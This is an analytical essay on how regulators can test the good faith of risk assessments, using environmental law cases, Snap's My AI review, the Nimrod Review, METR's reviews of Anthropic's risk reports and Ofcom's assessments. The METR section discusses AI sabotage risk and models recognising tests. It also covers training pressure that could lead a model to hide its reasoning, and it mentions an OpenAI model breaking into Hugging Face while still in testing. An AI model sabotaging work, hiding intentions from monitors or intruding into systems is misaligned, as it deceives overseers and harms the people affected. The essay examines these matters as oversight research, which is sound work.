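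When choosing a remedy in *Metcalf*, the court worried that a second assessment by the same agencies would be "a classic Wonderland case" of giving the verdict before the trial. It considered ordering a full environmental impact statement, but settled for a new assessment, free of the earlier commitment. If the case came back to court, the government would have to prove that it had done the work objectively and in good faith. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer redo a suspect assessment, but require it to show that the new conclusion wasn't settled in advance.

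In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit reviewed the second assessment and found that substantial questions remained. The Seattle Times' *Makah whale hunts illegal* (2003) summarised the outcome as two failures by the government to analyse the hunt adequately. The ruling lends some support to the majority's suspicion of the first assessment, though the court also based its decision on a separate law protecting marine mammals.

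### More deference since 2025

An agency in NOAA's position would probably find it easier to defend itself today. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the 2025 decision on the Utah railway, Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how deeply and widely they assess a project. He said judges should not interfere as long as the agency's choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness" and it reasonably explains its final decision. He called the act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and complained that some courts had reviewed impact statements far too aggressively.

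Lawyers disagreed at first about how new this was. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Supreme Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one. Lower courts have treated the ruling as important. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, one panel of judges in Washington, D.C., wrote that the era of searching review was over, or should be. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review of 44 later rulings by the law firm WilmerHale, found that agencies had won more than 80% of them.

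The Supreme Court case was not about predetermination, however, and agencies can still lose on that ground. WilmerHale describes an Alaska case in which the Forest Service built its own growth projections into a project's stated purpose, so that no other option could meet that purpose. The court held that this had effectively predetermined the outcome. In December 2025 a Montana court cancelled approvals for a forestry project near Yellowstone because the Forest Service had put off specifying the details that determined its environmental effects, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses*. The agency could not approve the work first and finish the required review later. A developer that launches a model and promises to assess its riskiest features "as we learn more" does much the same.

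Other changes have weakened the case against early commitments. *Metcalf* relied on regulations that required agencies to assess effects "at the earliest possible time". The White House has since withdrawn all its regulations under the act, including these, and made the withdrawal final in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Some courts were already harder to persuade. According to ACOEL, the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, finds predetermination only when an agency has irreversibly committed itself to a plan that depends on the assessment reaching a certain result. Tarn would probably pass that test, because it could pay the bank $5 million and delay the launch.

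AI regulators don't have to be so lenient. A judge who finds predetermination may cancel a government decision, which is a good reason to require strong proof, but a regulator that suspects it can begin by asking for more documents. Kavanaugh's reasoning also supports an early assessment. He wrote that the purpose of the law is to inform an agency's decision, and no document can inform a decision it has already made.

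It is less clear when an AI developer passes the point of no return. If it publishes a model's weights, it can never take them back, so the assessment has to come first. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model after launch, and Kleinfeld might have said that it had not yet passed that point. But withdrawing a model that millions of people use is much harder than delaying its launch. Some dangers also arise before launch. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so an assessment finished the day before release would have come too late for that risk.

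### Snap's five assessments

European and British data protection law requires an organisation to complete an impact assessment before it begins any high-risk use of personal data. Under Article 35 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, the assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), before going ahead.

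The ICO applied these rules to an AI product in 2023. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, had added My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology and could answer trivia questions, recommend nearby restaurants and join group chats. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on February 27 and for everyone on April 19. Snapchat, which many teenagers use, had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May.

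The regulator opened an investigation in June. On October 6 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that it might order Snap to act. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) reports a provisional finding that Snap's pre-launch assessment had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO's *Other decisions* (2024) records that the notice alleged breaches of both articles.

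Snap produced four versions of its assessment during 2023. *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, an account by the law firm Anthony Collins, describes their treatment of risk as a cursory, high-level table without explanation. According to *Snap My AI*, an account by the law firm Bird & Bird, Snap wrote in the early versions that the chatbot posed a high, unmitigated risk to children. A company that identifies such a risk must consult the regulator, and Snap had not done so.

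Snap sent the regulator a fifth version on November 22, which replaced the other four, and argued its case at a hearing on December 14. According to Bird & Bird, Snap now considered how generative AI differed from the technology it had used before, and how this affected the amount of especially sensitive data it handled, such as information about health or religion. It assessed the risks in more detail, including those to teenagers. It also named each safeguard and explained how and to what extent it would work.

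The Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without ordering Snap to do anything. The preliminary notice had called for a revised assessment, and the ICO (2024) regarded the fifth version as a significant development. The Commissioner was satisfied that this version complied with Article 35, and he accepted Snap's evidence that the sentence about children was a mistake and that Snap had never believed it. Boardman explains in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that this meant Snap had not breached the duty to consult either. In a closing statement, the ICO (2024) said that its investigation had led Snap to review the risks more thoroughly and to show that it had put suitable safeguards in place.

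CAIDP's *UK Privacy Watchdog Clears Snap's AI Chatbot After Review* quotes the decision as finding that Snap had complied "as of 22 November 2023". By then subscribers had been using My AI for almost nine months, so the assessment came too late to influence whether or how Snap launched it. The Commissioner did not confirm the provisional finding about the earlier versions, and Snap faced no visible consequences for being late. Another company might conclude that it can launch with a thin assessment and write a proper one if the regulator asks.

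On the other hand, the investigation produced a better assessment and apparently better safeguards, which may matter more to a 14-year-old user than a penalty would. Snap delivered the fifth version 47 days after the preliminary notice, which suggests that it could have done the work earlier. By then, though, it had months of experience with the chatbot and the regulator's criticisms to work from.

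Even if Snap's explanation is true, the mistaken sentence suggests that executives weren't using the assessment to decide whether to launch. Someone wrote that the product posed an unmitigated high risk to children, and the statement remained in documents that the company sent to a regulator. An executive who was relying on the assessment would surely have asked about it. A regulator can easily check for this problem by asking the person who approved a launch which finding in the assessment worried them most, and seeing whether they can answer.

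### An assessment built on a wrong premise

An organisation can also assess a risk in good time but take the answer for granted. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a police force that used cameras to scan people's faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected that the system had probably scanned his face while he was out in Cardiff and again at a protest.

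South Wales Police had written a data protection impact assessment for their facial recognition cameras, and a lower court had found it adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the use of the cameras breached the right to privacy because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had written their assessment on the basis that there was no such breach, so they could not have properly assessed the risks that followed from it or planned measures to deal with them.

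The police had discussed privacy at some length, and the court did not accuse them of dishonesty, but a mistaken legal premise determined the rest of their analysis. The judges also found that the police had never taken reasonable steps to find out for themselves whether the software was biased by race or sex, though there was no clear evidence that it was.

Premises of this kind are common in AI. Tarn might open its biology assessment by stating that "because the model refuses dangerous requests, only accidental misuse needs to be considered". The next forty pages could be careful but irrelevant, because people regularly use prompts to get around refusals. The regulator can find such premises by looking for statements that, if false, would make the rest of the assessment irrelevant. It should then ask who tested each one, and when.

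### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

Engineering offers a serious example of a conclusion that people had already accepted. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out how this had been allowed to happen, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

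Much of Haddon-Cave's criticism concerned the Nimrod's safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The customer was the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best chance to find the danger before it killed anyone. He concluded that the people involved wasted that chance because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, and so treated the work as paperwork.

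Thirty years without a particular accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. An accident with a 9.5% chance of happening each year would still have a one in twenty chance of not happening in 30 years, since 0.905^30 is about 5%. The record also doesn't reflect changes such as ageing parts or a new way of using the aircraft. AI developers have far shorter records. By the same calculation, two years without a catastrophe would only rule out an annual risk above 78%, yet a developer might naturally write that "our previous models caused no serious harm".

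BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" (work on them was unfinished) and about 30% "unclassified" (nobody had rated the risk). For many of these it recommended only further work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE's representatives at handover meetings in 2004 gave the customer the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

The ministry, as the customer, should have noticed, but its team had given the project to a relatively junior employee without enough supervision and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. The team later rated the fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began as "tolerable". QinetiQ never established what its role was, sent someone who was poorly briefed to the decisive meeting, and supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

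In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The crew landed safely, and Haddon-Cave saw the incident as a warning that should have made people re-examine the whole duct system. An assessment still open to revision would have taken in the new evidence, but the Nimrod's safety case was treated as finished once everyone had signed it.

A regulator could have caught much of this without knowing anything about aircraft. It could have counted the unfinished items in the hazard log and asked the independent reviewer to name the weakest part of the argument, which a reviewer who hadn't read the reports could not have done. Each check takes an hour. For an AI assessment, the regulator might count the tests that staff marked "to be completed" and judge whether the conclusion is too confident given that number.

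### Whether safety cases invite advocacy

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change them. He warned that they had encouraged a culture of "paper safety", and proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them much shorter, so that authors would think about danger instead of trying to prove its absence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic criticism in 2011. She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She preferred to have them look for ways it could fail.

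The same dispute has now reached AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is understandable, because by the time a developer writes its safety case, it has usually trained the model and wants to sell it. A team told to write a document ending in "the system is safe enough" has been given its conclusion before it starts the assessment.

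Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, share part of this worry, although they come from the field that developed safety cases and want to keep them. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and dropped much of the method. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when design begins and revise it until the aircraft is retired. They argue that an engine is safe because of the choices its designers made, and passing its tests is only part of their argument. AI safety cases are mostly written after development, and the argument tends to be that a model is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

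This is a fair criticism about timing. A developer that begins its safety case before training can still change the training data, the method or the size of the model, while one that begins a month before launch can add a filter or wait. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about biological weapons could change how it trains the model to limit its ability to help make them, and could consider the dangers of a new design before building it. They also object to separate safety cases for each stage of training, because a choice at one stage affects the risks at the next.

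Defenders reply that a written argument is easier to attack than a set of test results. Buhl and colleagues think spelling out each step helps developers and outsiders spot gaps that the author would otherwise have left implicit. In their example, the developer also has to state when the argument expires. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, and must prepare a new safety case once users' improvements exceed that allowance. This guards against one of the failings of the Nimrod safety case, a conclusion that stays in force after the facts have changed.

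The defenders' main answer to the charge of advocacy is that somebody else argues the other side. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, for example, require a written dissent. Other researchers have proposed that reviewers read a risk case, meaning an argument that the system is too dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful about this. They point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

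The Nimrod case is awkward for the defenders because it had an independent adviser, a customer who had to give approval, and a formal meeting at which anyone could object, yet none of them supplied real opposition. It is equally awkward for critics who think the format was to blame. QinetiQ's staff could have read the reports but didn't, and a table of test scores would not have helped if they hadn't read that either. Independent challenge seems to prevent advocacy only where the challengers have the time, the evidence and some reason to want to succeed.

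A regulator can find out whether a published dissent was a serious challenge to the assessment. Suppose a developer, Tarn, adopts OpenAI's procedure and publishes a dissent with its next safety case. The safety case author's deputy might write two paragraphs the evening before launch, saying that "no test is perfect". Or a biologist from another department might get the transcripts three weeks before launch, notice that nobody has tested the model with photographs, and predict that it would score above 70 on such a test. Tarn then runs the test, the model scores 81, and Tarn delays the launch until September.

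## What outside reviewers found behind one company's risk reports

Unlike the dissenting biologist at Tarn, an outside reviewer doesn't work for the company. A reviewer who can see unpublished material can check whether the company's evidence supports its public claims. METR has done this for Anthropic several times since August 2025 and has published both its criticisms and its agreement.

### How METR grades a report

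METR rates each of a report's main claims separately for adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. Information is adequate if the developer has explained its evidence clearly and left no ambiguity it could easily have resolved. Rigour depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about how strong that reasoning is. Agreement means that METR believes the claim, whether because of the report or other evidence.

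METR also grades each issue it finds as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim less certain but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough that METR disagrees with the conclusion.

METR gives separate ratings, so it can say that a claim is true but poorly supported. If Tarn's model had been harmless, a reviewer of the Friday test could have agreed with "We judge the risk to be low" and still given it a low rating for rigour. A regulator assessing good faith should look mainly at the ratings for information and rigour, because a careless developer can reach the right conclusion by luck.

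METR first used this method on Anthropic's report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. During the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down, which would make its reasoning much less useful as a warning.

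Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. The public therefore read a better report than the one Anthropic first wrote, which makes it harder for a regulator to tell how careful the company was before anyone checked. A regulator should ask for the draft report that the reviewer first saw. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and it recommends reading the review of the original.

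### A survey of 16 staff

The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the worry that a model able to do research without people could rapidly advance dangerous fields, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

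The key question in Anthropic's staff survey was whether, within three months, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic summarized the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4 ..." It gave METR the survey questions and described its follow-up with staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

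The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey result would have been the same if all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, which is not very low. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

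The survey's wording also leaned towards ruling out the risk. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The survey's title included the threshold that Anthropic was deciding on, and its opening line described staff's answers as one of the main inputs to that decision. METR thought this framing might nudge employees to understate the model's abilities, though it rated the issue minor and did not think it improper to mention the survey's purpose.

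Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported in the model's system card that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that Anthropic had selected people for follow-up because their answers implied more risk.

Following up on only the high answers can still make the result more accurate, as long as it only corrects misunderstandings. Suppose Tarn surveys 100 staff, of whom 20 believe that the model has crossed a threshold, and one in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Tarn gets 26 high answers, 18 from people who believe the threshold has been crossed and eight from people who misread the question. If it contacts all 26 and corrects the eight mistakes, it ends up with 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20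 than 26 was. But if a third of the 18 back down because they are talking to a colleague who would clearly prefer a different answer, Tarn reports 12.

METR rated the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A regulator could ask for the messages themselves. A developer could also contact a few people who gave low answers, so that staff don't learn that only high answers lead to questions.

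One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its summary still counted them among the participants who thought the model fell short. The original version of the review, as METR summarizes it, treated this as a significant issue. METR thought it would have been accurate to report that 15 people gave a chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. One answer out of 16 barely changes the result, but a reader who saw only the word "none" could not have found the error.

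METR also noticed that the report had dropped the word "modest" when describing the improvements staff had considered, which slightly overstated how much they had ruled out. METR expected Anthropic to correct both mistakes, so it removed both from its updated review, which still listed four significant issues and three minor ones, including the small number of respondents.

METR also raised objections that a better survey would not have answered. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that warning signs would appear in AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue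 for it.

### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. If METR had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the fact that people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field.

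In February, Anthropic could not yet have cited months of public use, and a regulator judging good faith has to consider only what the company knew when it published. Anthropic did have evidence that it left out of its report. It privately gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, further test results and examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered these meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. This material would have helped Anthropic's case, unlike the photographs that Tarn left out because they would have made its model look dangerous.

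Even with the private material, METR needed outside evidence before it would accept that the risk was "very low". So Anthropic was probably overconfident in February, although its conclusion has held up.

### The sabotage report did better

Anthropic published a separate report in February on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable. METR rated the information sufficient for every claim it assessed on that measure, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had described eight paths to a catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. METR found the reasoning sufficient for five of them but saw significant issues with the other three.

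METR could also read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It considered what kind of material each passage contained, whether the stated reason for removing it was true, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the passage affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and that the public would have learned little more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. Anthropic had labeled four of the five "intellectual property protection". One of those four contained no intellectual property, but METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive.

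A reader of the public report could not have made any of these checks. A regulator could ask the same four questions about any redacted assessment. The last is probably the most useful because it shows which redactions affect the conclusion.

The private exchanges sometimes revealed errors that had made the model look more dangerous. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments behind this result had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

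METR still had two major objections. It thought the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing its behaviour, and that Anthropic had not analysed this in enough depth. It also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, because the main evidence was again a small staff survey. The sabotage report did better mainly because its conclusion also rested on other evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards that would limit the damage.

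### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, in which it estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article based on METR's findings, compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

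The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. If the uncertainty about the true factor followed a bell curve centered on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the factor was above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but few readers of "not yet" would guess that the question was so open.

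The public report did express some doubt. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) said that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, and according to rud.is, the company kept its "low" rating for automated research with noticeably less conviction than before. General doubt about a rating is less useful to a reader than the specific admission that the factor might already have passed two.

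The admission mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

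### The redactions and the November announcement

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times.

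The public can't see most of the reasons for this conclusion. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was able to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

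The remaining evidence is much less decisive. In its main public calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert would be especially valuable here because they might interpret the same figures differently, but the redactions prevent any outsider from doing so.

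According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, gave the same reason but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

If faster progress at other laboratories is dangerous, this is arguably a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but Anthropic could still show the details to a regulator in confidence. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text only of documents they publish themselves. That duty may not apply to passages cut from a reviewer's report, so a regulator that wants those passages should ask for them soon.

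On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as going further and concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

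The announcement does not prove the August report was wrong. Anthropic had three more months of data by then, and Brinsa notes that newer unreleased models had made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a one-off jump. A regulator would want to know when Anthropic's staff first expected to meet the threshold. If they expected it in August, "not yet" left out the more important half of the test. If they changed their minds in October because of new results or METR's questions, the company acted as an honest company should.

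### Two readings of the same record

There is a good case that Anthropic acted in good faith, because it did several things that a company trying to deceive the public would have been foolish to do. It gave a critic unredacted reports, the wording of its survey and a draft of its own internal review, and it answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report. It admitted that some of its experiments were faulty. It disclosed the five higher survey answers before METR began its review. It also let METR publish its verdict that the evidence was inadequate, although it could have stopped publication.

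The case for suspicion is that the errors leaned towards reassurance. The survey could not record a low probability, and its framing favoured a reassuring answer. Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers were worrying, and it counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. Its first answer about training pressure was also too reassuring, and in August the public wording left out a doubt that appeared in the private version. The February report also overlooked the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological filters were off. METR or Anthropic found each problem only after the company had written a more reassuring account.

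These errors are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors would be, because four of them come from one survey. Whoever wrote it probably expected the model to fall short, and that one expectation can affect the answer options, the wording and the choice of whom to contact. The survey would then be poor work by people who believed their conclusion. The faulty sabotage experiments had made the model look more dangerous, which is also evidence that the company didn't tolerate only convenient mistakes.

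The August wording is harder to explain as carelessness, because someone at Anthropic had written the doubt down. The company may have cut that sentence to keep the public version short, or because the exact estimate was sensitive. But "roughly two" would have revealed little more than "not yet by a factor of 2" did. An investigator could read the earlier drafts, find out who cut the sentence, and ask them why.

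Overall, the reviews offer stronger evidence that Anthropic was honest than that it was diligent. Its next staff survey would be a useful test of its diligence. METR recommended surveying more people, wording questions neutrally, letting respondents record very low probabilities, and reporting how long each person had used the model. These changes would take almost no effort, so Anthropic would have difficulty defending another survey without them.

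### Reviewing by invitation

METR is not paid for this work, but it depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic has always had some control over what METR publishes. The terms changed several times in just over a year. For the 2025 pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information. While METR was reviewing the February report on automated research, Anthropic could veto the whole review. METR wrote that it wanted to limit this power to redactions in future.

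The terms did not improve steadily. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on September 1, METR (2026) drafted a summary for the model's system card and let Anthropic edit it before METR signed off on the final version. The veto was still in place when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they expected different terms for later work.

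| Review | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Automated research, finished April 2026 | Veto and redaction | No veto and no redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Editing, with METR's final approval | METR approved the edited text |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
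| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Redaction of unpublished information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

Anthropic redacted most heavily after METR's terms had improved. By November, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and according to Brinsa it had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It had also seen far more sensitive material than before, so Anthropic had more to remove. A reviewer who reports no redactions may therefore have seen nothing sensitive enough to redact.

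A veto can influence reviewers even if it is never used, because they may soften their wording to avoid it. METR reports that Anthropic's checks did not change METR's conclusions in the 2025 pilot or the October 2026 review, and its blunt verdict on the February report suggests that it did not soften its criticism much. But Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

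Anthropic also decided what METR could investigate. During the 2025 pilot, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether they would give the same answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is only slightly reassuring. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power it had used for its models.

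In the autumn of 2026, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached any conclusion. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as the time the work would take, but METR had no power to make it continue.

Access has continued to grow. Brinsa cites an October 15 Reuters headline reporting that Anthropic had granted METR "employee-level access" to its models. But Anthropic could withdraw that access. Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but he also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

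## What comparing many assessments and checking them later shows

METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did, but it was judging one company's documents soon after the company wrote them. A regulator that receives assessments from a whole industry can compare them with one another and, a year or two later, with what happened. Either comparison can expose problems in assessments that look reasonable on their own.

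### A hundred assessments under one standard

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, had its first chance to compare many companies' risk assessments in 2025, when companies wrote their first ones under the Online Safety Act. It requested and received 104 records, according to its report *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). The law firm Katten's summary, *New Year New Risk Assessment*, reports that 72 of them covered illegal content and 32 covered harm to children, and that together they ran to more than 10,000 pages.

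The act requires each assessment to be "suitable and sufficient". In a presentation to companies, Ofcom explained that an assessment must be specific to the service, reflect the service's risks accurately and include evidence for its judgements. The company must also consult Ofcom's risk profiles, which link features such as encrypted messaging to particular harms, and review its assessment at least once a year. The company gives each kind of harm its own risk level, and Ofcom expects it to choose the higher level if the evidence is inconclusive.

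Katten reports that many records were high quality and that almost all companies submitted them on time. But in 69 of the 104 records, the company named nobody as responsible for the assessment. Companies named someone in 29% of the records on illegal content and 44% of those on children, according to Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, which reports a talk by an Ofcom official. A missing name makes it harder for an investigator to find out whether anyone believed the rating, though it doesn't make the rating wrong.

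Companies also listed their safeguards without showing that the safeguards worked. Several had not detected a particular kind of harm and took this as evidence that the risk was low, even on services where they could see little of what users did.

An official could have found any of these faults by reading a single record, but the most revealing result came from reading the records together. WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that no service rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content.

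### What an unlikely pattern can prove

Any one of those ratings could be right. A puzzle game with no chat feature probably is low risk. But suppose that each of the 32 services with a children's assessment had a 10% chance of really being high risk. If those chances were independent, the chance that none of them was high risk would be

0.9^32 ≈ 3%

The figure would be 19% if each service had a 5% chance, and less than 0.1% if each had a 20% chance. The lower assumptions seem too generous, because the services Ofcom reviewed were generally the largest or riskiest, according to *What can we learn* by another law firm, Wiggin.

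There is also direct evidence about what children saw. *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), by the British suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, cites a survey in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content across six of the largest sites in the previous week. At least one of those sites must have reached more than 5% of the age group that week, because six sites reaching at most 5% each could have reached no more than 30% in total. It is hard to call 5% a week low, though whether it counts as "high" depends on Ofcom's definitions.

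The pattern suggests that some companies rated their services too low, but it doesn't identify them or show that they were dishonest. Companies may have misread "high" in the same way, or taken advice from the same few law firms. Still, they had a reason to prefer a low rating, because the measures a company must adopt depend on the risks it identifies. An honest high rating was also possible. Wiggin describes a video games company that rated itself high risk for illegal hate speech despite its moderation, because of the size of its service and the number of reports about voice chat. Ofcom presented this as good practice.

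A regulator that finds such a pattern should therefore use it to decide where to look first. It could rank the services by outside evidence of harm, such as surveys, user complaints and police reports, then ask the companies at the top to justify their ratings.

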